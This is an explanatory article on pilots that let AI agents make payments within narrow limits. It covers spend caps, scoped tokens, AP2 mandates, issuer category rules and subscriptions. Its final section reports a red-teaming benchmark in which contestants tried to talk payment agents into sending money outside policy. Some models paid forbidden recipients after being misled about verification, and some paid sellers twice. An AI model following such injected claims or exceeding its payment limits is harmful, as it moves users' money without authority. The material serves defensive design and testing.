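# Domain-limited pilots of AI agent payments

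## What is a domain-limited pilot of AI agent payments?

A domain-limited pilot of AI agent payments is a trial in which a company lets an AI system spend real money within a narrow area, limited to named vendors, one category of purchase, or one subscription. The amounts are usually small and the users few. The AI system can buy the wrong thing, pay twice or fall for a fraud, and a company would rather discover these problems on small purchases such as groceries than on larger payments such as payroll. A domain limit is the rule that confines the agent to its area. A live pilot is a broader term for any trial with real money and a restricted set of users, vendors or amounts.

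### Payment agents and standing orders

A payment agent is an AI system that can start or complete a payment for a person or a company. Automatic payments are much older than AI agents. With a standing order, the customer chooses the payee, sum and date in advance, and the bank repeats the payment until the customer cancels it. A payment agent is instead given a goal and makes some of these choices itself. If asked to keep a kitchen stocked for under $150 a month, it chooses what to buy, when to buy it and how much to spend. If given more discretion, it also chooses the shop.

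In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe this as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". They are concerned about a mismatch between agents and payment systems. Card networks and bank transfer systems follow fixed rules, so the same instruction has the same result every time. The language models inside agents generate text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different purchases on different days. An agent's good performance one month is therefore evidence, but not proof, that it will perform well the next, and pilots are largely meant to gather such evidence.

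*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, uses a stricter definition. It reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds money or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions on its own, deals with outside systems, and does not need human approval for each transaction. It classes tools that wait for a person's confirmation as co-pilots. Pilots can involve either kind, so "payment agent" in the wider sense covers both.

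### The path of one card payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the week's groceries and pay by card. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The user states what the agent should buy and how much it may spend. Some systems store this as a mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised.
2. The agent fills a basket at the grocer's online shop and submits the order with a payment credential. This may be a scoped credential, a token that works only for a stated vendor, amount, period or agent.
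3. The grocer, usually through a payment processor, sends the charge to its own bank, known as the acquirer.
4. The acquirer passes a request for authorisation to the card network, which routes it to the issuer, the bank or company that issued the user's card.
5. The issuer checks the account, the available funds, signs of fraud and any spending rules on the card, and approves or declines. The answer returns along the same path, normally within seconds.
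6. The money follows later. The grocer submits the final amount, the network works out what each bank owes, the issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer pays the grocer. The issuer collects from the user.

A limit can be applied at several points on this path, by parties with different information. The company that operates the agent can see the user's request and the whole basket, and it can place an authorisation check, a fixed rule outside the AI model, between steps 2 and 3. The issuer at step 5 ordinarily sees the payee, the type of business and the total, but not the goods. It can therefore refuse a charge from an electronics shop, but only the price could show it that the agent had ordered forty lemons instead of four.

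Davidovic and Tourpe divide the payment process into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent turns a request into a structured instruction. In the control and authorisation layer, fixed rules, including the issuer's, determine whether the instruction is accepted. In the settlement layer, networks and banks move the money. They would keep the model's unpredictable reasoning in the intent layer and let only rule-bound systems approve and execute payments. They offer this as a design principle and do not claim that existing products follow it, so anyone assessing a pilot has to check where its limits are enforced.

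The path also varies with the product. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes three early arrangements. A browser agent fills the basket and hands the checkout to the user, who types in the card details. An integrated tool triggers a payment with a card the shop or service already has on file. An AI platform collects money from the user and then pays the vendor in a separate transaction. In this last arrangement, the user's issuer may see the platform as the payee, not the grocer, so a rule on the user's card that permits only the grocer would block the order. If the rule permitted the platform instead, the vendor limit would have to apply to the platform's own payment.

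### Three things called a sandbox

People in payments use "sandbox" for three different set-ups, so a claim that an agent "passed in the sandbox" means little until we know which one the speaker has in mind.

A test environment is a technical sandbox that simulates payments. *Test your integration*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, describes test card numbers and keys that let developers imitate transactions without moving money or using the card networks. Developers can check whether the agent copes with a declined card, whether it pays twice when a reply is lost, and whether the authorisation check refuses 51 dollars under a 50-dollar cap. Engineers can also attack the agent freely. They cannot learn whether a household wanted the groceries the agent chose, because nothing is delivered. Some technical questions also stay open, since Stripe tells developers that its test mode is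 not meant for load testing.

A live pilot runs the same software with a real vendor, issuer and customers. It can show how often users keep, return or dispute what the agent bought, whether the issuer's fraud filters block legitimate agent payments, and whether limits that held in simulation also hold in production. The results apply only to the vendors, amounts and users in the trial, so a pilot in which an agent orders well from one grocer doesn't show whether it can choose between two.

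A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, runs one for live tests with real consumers. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, tests are typically small and short, and firms still need the proper authorisation for any regulated activity, which the FCA restricts to the agreed test. The FCA may waive one of its own rules for the test, but not national or international law, and a letter promising no enforcement action does not change the firm's liability to consumers. A test can establish which rules apply to a product and what protection its customers need. Admission does not certify that a product is safe, and the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* warns firms against applying to gain endorsement.

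One trial can be both a live pilot and a regulatory sandbox test. The FCA also runs a "Digital Sandbox", but this is a test environment where firms build prototypes on data sets that the regulator makes available.

### What a pilot can limit

The vendor, category and subscription settings define the domain. The other settings limit how much the agent can do within it, for how long and for how many people. Visa's paper gives example limits for early agents: up to £30 a transaction or £100 a day, at most five transactions per run, and an allowlist, which means the agent can pay only approved merchants.

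In a hypothetical pilot, a company gives 500 users an agent that shops at one online grocer. Each user places about four orders a month. For each user, the agent may spend at most 50 dollars per payment and 150 dollars per month, and may make at most two payments a day.

| Dimension | What the limit fixes | Grocery example (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Which businesses the agent may pay | One online grocer |
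| Category | Which kinds of purchase it may make | No rule beyond the choice of grocer |
| Subscription | Which recurring charge it may start, renew or pay | None |
| Amount | The largest payment, and the total over a period | 50 dollars a payment, 150 dollars a month |
| Frequency | How many payments it may make in a given time | Two a day |
| Duration | When its authority to pay ends | Not fixed |
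| Number of users | How many people take part | 500 |
| Approval step | Which payments wait for a person's confirmation | Not fixed |

Three payments at the 50-dollar maximum use up the monthly cap, and the agent could make them within two days. Four orders fit under the monthly cap only if they average 37.50 dollars or less, so a household that regularly spends 45 dollars per order will have its fourth order refused. Across all users, the pilot produces about 2,000 payments a month.

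Companies that describe limits like these often leave out what happens when a payment exceeds the limit and what the limit applies to. In Visa's account, a payment above the limit waits for the customer to confirm it, so an agent with a 50-dollar cap can still spend more if the customer agrees. A cap enforced by an authorisation check that refuses the payment is much stricter. Visa also distinguishes limits for a single task, for one agent, and for all the agents a user runs on a platform. If the 150-dollar limit applies to each agent, a user with two agents can spend 300 dollars.

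### Where a pilot sits on a scale of autonomy

Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels. At Level 0, the agent only advises, and people take every action. At Level 1, it can propose and execute pre-approved types of transactions within strict limits, while people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, it carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review the results periodically. At Level 3, it runs a portfolio or a financial operation, and people set only high-level goals and constraints.

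A typical domain-limited pilot belongs at Level 1. The grocery agent executes one pre-approved type of transaction, and anything else goes to a person or fails. Mao and colleagues focus most of their security analysis on Levels 2 and 3, where they see risks that supervised agents do not pose. A company moves towards these levels when it loosens a pilot's limits.

The scale combines how much an agent can do with how closely a person watches it, although a company can adjust the two separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without its user, and agency as its capacity to act, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy. A grocery agent that pays without asking is similar. Domain limits reduce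 its agency, while an approval step would reduce its autonomy.

Feng and colleagues use a separate five-level scale, which runs from the user as operator to the user as observer. A user who only confirms payments the system flags is an "approver" (Level 4). The same grocery pilot can therefore rank near the bottom of one published scale and near the top of another. A company that announces "more autonomy" for its agent may have added vendors, removed a confirmation screen, or both, and these changes carry different risks.

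### Containing failures and gathering evidence

A company runs a pilot to learn how the agent behaves, and limits it to contain failures. Visa expects agents to gain authority over more sensitive payments once they have proved reliable in low-risk ones. The low-risk payments must therefore provide enough evidence to judge reliability, but tightening the limits reduces that evidence. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, which cover financial products in general, call for customer groups large enough to give statistically relevant data while the firm manages the risk to those customers. Most participants at an FCA event thought three to six months was an appropriate length for a test.

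In the grocery example, suppose the company cuts the number of users from 500 to 50. The agent's maximum monthly spending falls to a tenth, and so does the number of monthly payments, from about 2,000 to about 200. A fault that occurs once in every 1,000 payments would appear about twice a month in the larger pilot but only about once every five months in the smaller one, so a three-month pilot with 50 users could easily end without a single case.

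A pilot with fewer users has to run longer to have the same chance of revealing a rare fault. The other limits leave gaps that extra time can't fill. With only one vendor on the allowlist, the company can't learn how the agent chooses among shops or whether a fraudulent one would fool it. With a 50-dollar cap, the company can't see how the agent handles a 400-dollar order, so any later decision to raise the cap has to be made without direct evidence at the higher amount.

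An approval step can stop bad payments without reducing the number of orders that the agent prepares, but it does not fully resolve the trade-off. The FCA's *regulatory sandbox* report sketched such a design for automated investment advice. A firm would offer its advice platform to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through. The firm could compare its algorithm with human judgement while the reviewers caught the errors. The method has two weaknesses for a payment agent. Grocery customers are not professional reviewers, and Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions with little care, so a confirmed order is weak evidence of a correct one. The trial also does not test unattended payment, so if the company later removes the confirmation screen, the agent will be running for the first time without a customer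 checking its orders.

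## How is an agent held to one vendor, category or subscription?

A company can restrict a payment agent in five places: the model's instructions, the software tool the agent pays with, the payment credential, the issuer's rules for the card, and a separate balance that holds only the pilot's money. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how hard it would be for a confused or manipulated agent to pay someone else. But the stronger restrictions often have to be applied with less information about the purchase, so a company that wants to restrict both the vendor and the goods needs limits in more than one place.

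| Place | Who enforces the limit | What the enforcer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Nobody outside the AI model | Anything the company can put into words |
| Payment tool | The company that runs the agent | Payee, basket, amount, running total, number of payments |
| Credential | The payment processor, card network or wallet behind it | Seller, amount, currency, expiry, sometimes the agent |
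| Issuer's rules | The issuer, sometimes after asking the company | Type of business, country, amount, running total, sometimes the merchant |
| Reserved balance | The bank or account provider | Money remaining, and the payee if the reserve names one |

### Instructions and the payment tool

The simplest limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "buy only from this grocer and spend at most $50". An instruction alone doesn't enforce the limit, because the model may misread it, lose track of it in a long task, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The threat model of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. Instructions still help, because a well-instructed agent proposes fewer payments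 that later checks have to block.

An agent normally pays by calling a tool, ordinary software that sends the order, so the tool is the natural place for an authorisation check. In the grocery pilot, the tool could accept only a basket number. The grocer would be fixed in the code, and the agent would have no field for entering another shop. The tool would compare the basket with the $50 limit, add it to the month's total and count the day's payments. Because it can read the basket, it could also stop orders for unusual quantities, such as forty lemons.

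The tool limits only the payments that pass through it. If the agent also has a browser and the user's card number, it can enter that number at any online checkout. The company also has to keep the rules and the running total where the agent cannot edit them.

### Credentials that work for one seller

A scoped credential removes the need to give the agent a card number. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with Stripe, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out. As OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out, OpenAI then sends the card details and a set of limits, called an allowance, to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a token, and OpenAI passes the token to the merchant to complete the order. The allowance has six fields, all compulsory:

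| Field | What it fixes | Value for a $38 grocery order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `reason` | The kind of use; `one_time` is the only accepted value | `one_time` |
| `max_amount` | The largest charge, in cents | 3800 |
| `currency` | The currency of the charge | `usd` |
| `checkout_session_id` | The checkout to which the payment belongs | This basket's session |
| `merchant_id` | The merchant who may use the token | The grocer |
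| `expires_at` | The time after which the token stops working | Later the same day |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's own reference, *Delegate payment*, describes the same fields. So does Adyen, a second payment processor, which identifies the merchant by its Adyen merchant account number. The grocer remains the seller. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the grocer handles refunds and chargebacks, and its name appears on the customer's card statement. A vendor rule at the issuer can therefore still work.

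These fields make a stolen or misused token nearly useless elsewhere, but they do not restrict an agent to one grocer for a month, because the merchant's identifier comes from the checkout in progress. If the user and agent then checked out at an electronics shop, OpenAI would request a second token for that shop, and it would be valid. A pilot has to check its allowlist earlier, when the software decides whether to request a token.

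OpenAI requires merchants to complete tests in a test environment before launch. They must create a delegated payment token, simulate a declined card and repeat requests to check that a retry does not create a second order. The required tests do not include trying to charge more than the token's maximum or to use the token at another merchant, so a company running a pilot should add both.

Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first credential compatible with OpenAI's specification, and its limits look similar. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a maximum amount and a currency, while an expiry time is optional. It also requires an object with the seller's details, but both identifiers inside that object are marked optional. Stripe describes the tokens as granted to a single seller's account, so a careful developer would fill in the seller and then test what happens when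 the identifiers are left out.

Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* describes a record that lets a company track the amount captured so far and, once the token stops working, see which of four reasons applies: the seller used up the allowed amount, the token expired, the seller resolved it, or the issuer revoked it.

In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the token's maximum amount, expiry and seller, and can revoke the token at any time. "Agent" here means the whole application, including its ordinary code, so the security of the limit depends on which part of the application fills in these fields. If fixed code always enters the grocer's identifier and caps the amount at $50, the model cannot change the limit. But if the model chooses the values, a manipulated model can produce a correctly scoped token for the wrong shop.

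Visa attaches the credential to the agent as well as to the purchase. In the design that Visa calls Visa Intelligent Commerce, the user enrols a card, confirms their identity with the issuer and sets up a passkey, a login credential bound to their device. Visa then supplies a token that only this agent can use on the user's behalf. When the user gives an instruction, they confirm it with the passkey. The agent requests credentials for a specific amount and merchant, and Visa makes two comparisons:

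1. It compares the agent's request with the instruction that the user confirmed.
2. When the merchant submits the charge, it compares the charge with the agent's earlier request.

The first comparison should catch an agent that asks for $380 after the user approved $38, and the second should catch a merchant that charges $58 for a $38 basket. Comparing vendors also requires recognising the same shop under two identifiers. The agent reports one, perhaps from the shop's website, and the merchant's bank sends another through the card network. Visa says a mechanism to link them must be available alongside the service. In early 2026, Visa still described the product as in development and deployment, with features that may not be available in every market.

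### Mandates under AP2

AP2 lets a user sign limits in advance so that an agent can buy while the user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The current version, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the credential provider, typically a digital wallet, verifies it before releasing a payment credential. If a card network is involved, it also verifies the Payment Mandate.

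Each mandate starts "open", as a list of constraints that the user approves on a trusted screen that isn't run by an AI model. The agent then fills a basket, and the merchant signs the contents and price. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket and presents both versions. The verifiers check the signatures and test the closed mandate against each constraint in the open one. AP2 requires them to do this in deterministic code, even if a language model runs other parts of their service.

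A mandate for the grocery pilot could use these constraints:

| Constraint | Who verifies it | Value in the grocery pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed merchants | Merchant | The grocer |
| Line items | Merchant | Approved products and exact quantities |
| Allowed payees | Credential provider, network | The grocer |
| Allowed payment instruments | Credential provider, network | One card |
| Amount range | Credential provider, network | At most $50 |
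| Budget | Credential provider, network | $150 in total |
| Agent recurrence | Credential provider, network | Repeated payments allowed |
| Execution date | Credential provider, network | This month only |

One further constraint ties a payment to its Checkout Mandate, and another restricts which payment initiation firms (companies that start bank transfers for customers) may take part.

Two rules in this table restrict the vendor. Under the allowed-merchants rule, the merchant itself checks whether it is on the list, so a dishonest one could skip the check. A party that gains nothing from the sale does the same check under the allowed-payees rule, so a pilot should always include that rule. No second party checks the line items, although the signed mandates and receipts would give the user evidence in a dispute.

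In these designs, line items come closest to limiting what goods the agent can buy. The basket must contain exactly the quantities in the mandate, chosen from lists of acceptable products, and nothing else. If the mandate is for four lemons, a basket of forty fails. This makes shopping less flexible, because a household that asks for "food for the week" would need to approve every acceptable product by its identifier, and the current rule does not let the agent split one list over several orders.

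AP2 does not fully support some of the pilot's other limits. The budget covers the whole life of the mandate, so the user would have to sign a new $150 mandate every month. The recurrence rule offers daily, weekly and longer intervals, or payment on demand, but has no setting for two payments a day. The current list of constraints also has none for product categories, which the "Intent Mandate" in an earlier version of AP2 could name. Developers may define their own constraints, but these help only if the verifiers also install the code to evaluate them.

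AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so $50 is 5000. It defines the budget only as a number, and its example of 1000.00 appears to be in whole dollars. A developer who enters 15000 for the $150 budget could therefore authorise $15,000. A test payment just above $150 would reveal the mistake.

To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids the agent from approving several overlapping purchases under one open mandate, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow this rule. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to, so it is worth asking whether the provider chosen for a pilot does.

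### Issuer's rules and merchant category codes

Category limits mostly come from the card system and long predate AI agents. *Spend Controls for AI Agents*, a guide from the financial technology company Meow, defines a merchant category code as a four-digit label that card networks attach to every merchant. Code 5411, for example, covers grocery stores and supermarkets. The authorisation request includes the code, and the issuer checks it against the categories that the card allows. Because the code describes the merchant rather than the items bought, a grocery limit can still allow purchases that aren't groceries.

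*Merchant Brand Controls*, from the payments company Airwallex, treats the category as a property of the transaction rather than the merchant, so one company may appear under different categories. A category rule may therefore block a legitimate order from the intended merchant. Airwallex also lets customers restrict a card to particular merchant brands, which suits a one-vendor pilot better.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows how a company can give each agent its own virtual card. The company can list the allowed categories, set limits per payment or over a period, and make the card single-use. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* adds limits by merchant country. Control by merchant identifier existed only as a private preview, so companies had to request access. Several details matter when a company writes the rules:

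- An amount limit for groceries does not block other shops. The company must separately list groceries as the only allowed category.
- A new card with no spending limit receives a default of $500 a day, more than three times the grocery pilot's monthly cap.
- A limit on the cardholder applies across all their cards, so a second agent does not double the monthly cap.
- Stripe's running total can lag by up to 30 seconds. If a household has spent $110 this month, two $38 orders a few seconds apart could both pass and bring the total to $186.
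- A merchant can post tips and fees after the issuer approves the payment, and these can take the final charge over the limit.

A company can limit an agent to one vendor without the private preview by using Stripe's real-time authorisation. When a merchant tries to charge the card, Stripe sends the company's server the amount, the merchant's name, category and location, and any notes the company attached to the card. The server has two seconds by default to approve or decline the charge before Stripe applies the card's default rules. A server failure could remove the vendor check and leave only the category and amount limits, so those should be tight enough to work without it.

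In Stripe's example, the card's note gives the allowed merchant as "supplier_acme", but the request names it "Acme Supplies". A server that compared the two as plain text would decline a legitimate payment, while a looser comparison could accept a shop with a similar name. The company therefore has to record how the approved vendor appears in card requests, which it can learn from a small first purchase.

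### Reserved balances

A separate balance limits the pool of money itself, whereas the limits so far all restrict access to a larger pool. The simplest version is a prepaid card with $150 on it. Purchases are declined once the money runs out, but the balance doesn't limit where the agent can spend it, so the card also needs a vendor or category rule.

India's UPI Reserve Pay combines the two. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, is the country's system for instant payments between bank accounts. With Reserve Pay, the user approves a block on part of their balance for a particular merchant. The money stays in the user's account, but the user cannot spend it elsewhere while the block lasts. The merchant can collect it in several payments, without the user approving each one, until the reserve runs out or the block ends.

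For the grocery pilot, the equivalent would be a $150 reserve for the grocer. Without relying on the agent, the bank would know how much remained and who could collect it. But a reserve doesn't limit how quickly the money is spent, so a single mistaken order could use all of it unless the tool or the merchant enforced the $50 limit. If the agent can refill the reserve from the main account, the $150 no longer limits its total spending.

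Reserve Pay works on bank accounts, whereas OpenAI's delegated payment accepts only cards. AP2 started with cards, and its roadmap still lists real-time bank transfers such as UPI, although its example of allowed payment instruments includes a UPI account.

### Two attempts to spend $38

Suppose a household in the grocery pilot has spent $80 this month. The agent submits a $38 order at the grocer. Later that day, after reading a misleading product page, it tries to pay $38 to an electronics shop. The table shows how each check would treat the two attempts if it were the only one in place.

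| Check | $38 order at the grocer | $38 payment to the electronics shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount, monthly total and daily count | Passes; monthly total becomes $118 | Passes; total would become $156 without the cap, so the cap declines it |
| Allowlist in the payment tool | Passes | Declines: the shop is not on the list |
| Token already issued for the grocer | Passes | Declines: the token names another seller |
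| AP2 allowed payees | Passes | Declines before the agent receives a credential |
| Issuer's category rule, groceries only | Passes | Declines: wrong type of business |
| $150 reserved for the grocer | Passes; $32 remains | Declines: the shop has no claim on the reserve |

The monthly cap catches the second payment by luck. The $38 payment is under the $50 limit and is only the second of the day, but it would bring the month's total to $156. If the household had spent $40 beforehand instead of $80, the total would have been $116 and the payment would have passed every amount check. Only a check on the payee or the type of business reliably distinguishes the two attempts.

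With all the checks in place, the tool's allowlist blocks the payment first, so no request reaches the card network. The later checks matter if the agent bypasses the tool. If it tries to reuse the grocer's token, the processor should refuse. If it has the number of a card restricted to groceries, the issuer declines the charge because the shop's category code isn't for groceries.

Another supermarket would normally have the same category code as the grocer, so the category rule would approve the payment and only a check on the merchant itself would stop it. The token check also fails if the model can request a new token and choose the seller.

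### Subscriptions

An agent signs up for a subscription once, and the vendor's billing system then collects the fee each month. A check in the agent's payment tool does not cover those renewals, because the vendor starts them. The limit has to be attached to the credential, or enforced by the issuer or bank, as a recurring mandate that states how much the vendor may collect and how often.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol supports checkouts for subscriptions, but its delegated payment allows only one-time use. The allowance can cover a first charge but has no setting for renewals. The vendor needs another arrangement to collect those, and how much the user can lose depends on that arrangement's limits.

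*Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide from the billing software company Orb, describes recurring tokens that allow several charges within a monthly limit. Stripe rejects a charge above the limit, and Orb does not then try the customer's usual card, because that would defeat the limit. Stripe's public reference for creating a token lists a maximum and an expiry but no monthly interval, so a company planning a subscription pilot should confirm how to set one.

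Suppose the grocer sells a delivery plan with a free first month, then $12 a month, and the user sets a limit of $15 a month. When the free month ends, the $12 charge passes without anyone having to approve it again. Once a customer has a stored token, Lago, another billing company, automatically collects the next invoice above zero and leaves Stripe to enforce the limits. If the user wanted only the trial, the token should expire before the free month ends.

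A price rise to $14 also passes, but a rise to $16 fails. Setting the limit at exactly $12 would block every increase, but a small tax increase could then interrupt a plan the user wants to keep. A second $12 plan would bring the month's total to $24, so a monthly limit would block the second charge, while a per-payment limit would allow both.

AP2's recurrence rule can limit an agent to one payment a month and, say, twelve in total. The rule covers an agent reusing its own mandate, not a vendor collecting a renewal unprompted. The wording of the maximum could also be misread. A payment passes if the maximum is at least equal to the "current occurrences", so a developer who counts only earlier payments, and not the one being checked, would let a thirteenth through.

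| Action | Agent's payment tool | One-time credential | Recurring credential with a monthly limit | Issuer's card limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a free trial | Can refuse or ask the user | No charge to check | No charge to check | No charge to check |
| Trial converts | Does not see it | Does not cover it | Allows it within the limit | Allow it within the limits |
| Price rises | Does not see it | Does not cover it | Declines it only above the limit | Decline it only above the limits |
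| Start a duplicate plan | Can look for an existing plan | Can pay for each plan separately | Declines it if the total is too high | Decline it if the total is too high |
| Renew | Does not see automatic renewals | Does not cover it | Allows it until the token expires | Allow it while the card is active |
| Cancel | Can refuse or ask the user | No effect | Revoking it stops payments only | Freezing the card stops payments only |

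Payment controls barely cover cancellation. Revoking a token or freezing a card stops the money, but the contract may continue and the vendor may still claim the fee. Spending limits also won't stop an agent from canceling the wrong plan, because no money moves. If the agent can manage subscriptions, the company has to control cancellation in the tool the agent uses, for example by requiring the user to confirm which plan should end.

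## Do the limits hold when the agent errs or is attacked?

An unpermitted payment goes through only if the agent requests a payment that breaks its limits and the payment controls fail to block it. Most published tests of AI agents measure only the agent's behaviour. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured both the agent's behaviour and the controls by sending the same attacks to the same models with and without an authorisation check. The check stopped every payment to a recipient outside the allowlist, whereas a small number went through without it. But this result covers only who received the money, and other tests have found agents paying twice or overpaying while staying within budget.

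### How the benchmark works

The attacks come from a public contest run between March and August 2026 by APort Technologies, which develops authorisation software for AI agents. Participants tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money outside its policy. The three hardest levels carried prizes of $500, $1,000 and $5,000. The contest produced 4,371 usable attacks from 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them in one week in March. Each session was one participant's attempt.

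Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models received each attack in two versions, one with only the attacker's last message and one with the whole sequence of messages. Each version ran in two set-ups. In one, the payment tool executed any transfer the model requested. In the other, fixed code checked each transfer against the policy and blocked any that broke a rule. This code followed the Open Agent Passport, APort's specification for such checks. The model, prompt, settings and payment tool were the same in both set-ups. Of 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

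The policy depended on the level at which the participant had written the attack:

| Level | Whom the agent may pay | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anyone | At most $50,000 |
| 2 | Three named recipients | At most $2,500 |
| 3 | One named recipient | At most $500, with a daily cap |
| 4 | One named recipient | At most $1,000, with caps, an audit code and protection against duplicates |
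| 5 | Nobody | No permission to pay |

Only Levels 2 to 4 are relevant to a domain-limited pilot, because their policies permit some recipients and forbid others. Level 1 forbids no recipients. At Level 5, the prompt instructed the model to call the payment tool and stated that a guard would intercept the call. The models made payments in 5,362 of 22,320 runs without the check and in none of 20,109 runs with it. This confirms that the code can refuse every payment, but it is weak evidence of how easily an attacker can fool a model.

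### Results with and without the check

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Roughly one run in 550 sent money to a forbidden recipient without the check, and none did with it. With the check, 25,370 runs still contained a successful payment, so the zero did not come from blocking everything. The check evaluated 25,640 transfers and blocked 187 of them: 148 for a forbidden recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and nine for a missing audit code.

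The figure of 140 includes only payments to wrong recipients. It excludes any payment above the cap to an approved recipient, so it may understate how often the models broke their limits.

Almost all the successful payments came from Level 4, where the instructions tell the agent to process documented transfers to the approved recipient. Attackers at this level often obtained a payment, but nearly always to the one address the policy already allowed. Level 3 looks most like the grocery pilot, with one recipient and simple caps, but it produced very little evidence because the models requested so few payments. The check evaluated only six transfers and refused two.

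The two columns in the table do not cover the same set of runs. Some runs never finished, and two models have no results for whole conversations with the check in place. The check might therefore not have been tested against some of the most effective attacks. To correct for this, Uchibeke also compared only the runs that exist in both set-ups, with the same model, attack and version. In these 68,970 pairs, the models alone made 105 unpermitted payments and the models behind the check made none. The other 35 of the 140 unpermitted payments came from runs without a counterpart.

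The models requested payments about as often with the check (25,420 runs) as without it (25,362 runs), so the check did not succeed by making them more cautious. In 1,220 pairs, however, the model requested a payment in only one of the two runs. Models vary from run to run, and a refusal can change what a model does next.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), an earlier report on the same contest, reported that attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The attackers differed as well as the policy, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the check, a problem that matching helps address.

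### A few sessions produced most of the failures

The 140 unpermitted payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels. One session accounts for 67 of them and ten sessions for 90%. A participant who finds an approach that works can resubmit it with small changes, and the benchmark then replays every variant on 14 models. The runs from one session tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand attacks by different people.

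Uchibeke therefore counts each session as one independent observation. Recording zero failures with the check in place is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.38% per session. Treating every run as independent would give an upper limit of 0.0043% per run, which is far lower than the evidence supports.

The failures also cluster by method. One family of attacks misled the models about whether someone had already verified the recipient. It comprised 103 attempts from eight sessions, but it succeeded against seven models and caused 111 of the 113 unpermitted payments at Level 2 when the models saw whole conversations. None of these attacks succeeded against the check, which compares the recipient with the allowlist and does not use claims made about the recipient in the conversation.

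A company testing its own agent can make the same mistake. If its engineers write five attacks and run each 1,000 times, they learn a lot about how the agent handles those five but little about how it would handle an attack they didn't test.

### Models that made no unpermitted payments

Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4, but this does not show that a company could choose one of them and do without the check. These five still requested payments under attack. On the prompts that every model received, each of the 14 requested payments in between 33% and 40% of runs. The five models' behaviour at Level 1, where any recipient was allowed and only the model's own judgement could prevent a payment, did not predict their results at the stricter levels.

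The attacks also transferred poorly between models. No attack at Levels 2 to 4 defeated more than five of the 14 models, and many defeated only one. If no attack defeated a particular model, the reason may be that nobody in the contest wrote one suited to it. The prizes were modest, most of the money was reserved for Level 5, and each model faced each version of an attack only once per set-up. Some of the apparent resistance also came from outside the models. In 538 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the provider's filter rejected the message before the model saw it, and the benchmark counted these as runs without a payment.

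Tests by another company suggest that the choice of model does matter, but that one version's good record doesn't necessarily apply to other versions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks each. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid small sums in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Claude Fable 5.1 made such errors in four tasks. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

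These are single runs from a company that sells access to the models it tested, so small differences between models may not hold in other tests. But a business that runs its pilot with Opus and then switches to Sonnet to save money would be unwise to rely on the pilot's results. An allowlist outside the model would still apply after the switch.

### What APort Vault leaves open

Uchibeke, who founded APort, designed, ran and analysed a benchmark of the specification that the company develops, and the paper is a preprint. But the main result comes from the record of executed transfers, with no judgement by Uchibeke or an AI model, and others can recompute it from the released data and code. They can't tell from the data how the check would perform in a different payment system.

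The benchmark uses one payment tool in a simulated bank, so it does not test an agent that can pay without calling that tool. At Level 4, the tested implementation also required a confirmation code that the published policy does not enforce, so the zero at that level is evidence only for the stricter version.

Every run contains an attack, so the benchmark can't measure how often the check would block ordinary customers. If a grocer appeared under an unexpected name in a card request, the check could wrongly refuse many payments without affecting any of Uchibeke's figures. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the permitted payments were legitimate. If an attacker persuaded the grocery agent to order $50 of unwanted food from the approved grocer, the check would permit the payment.

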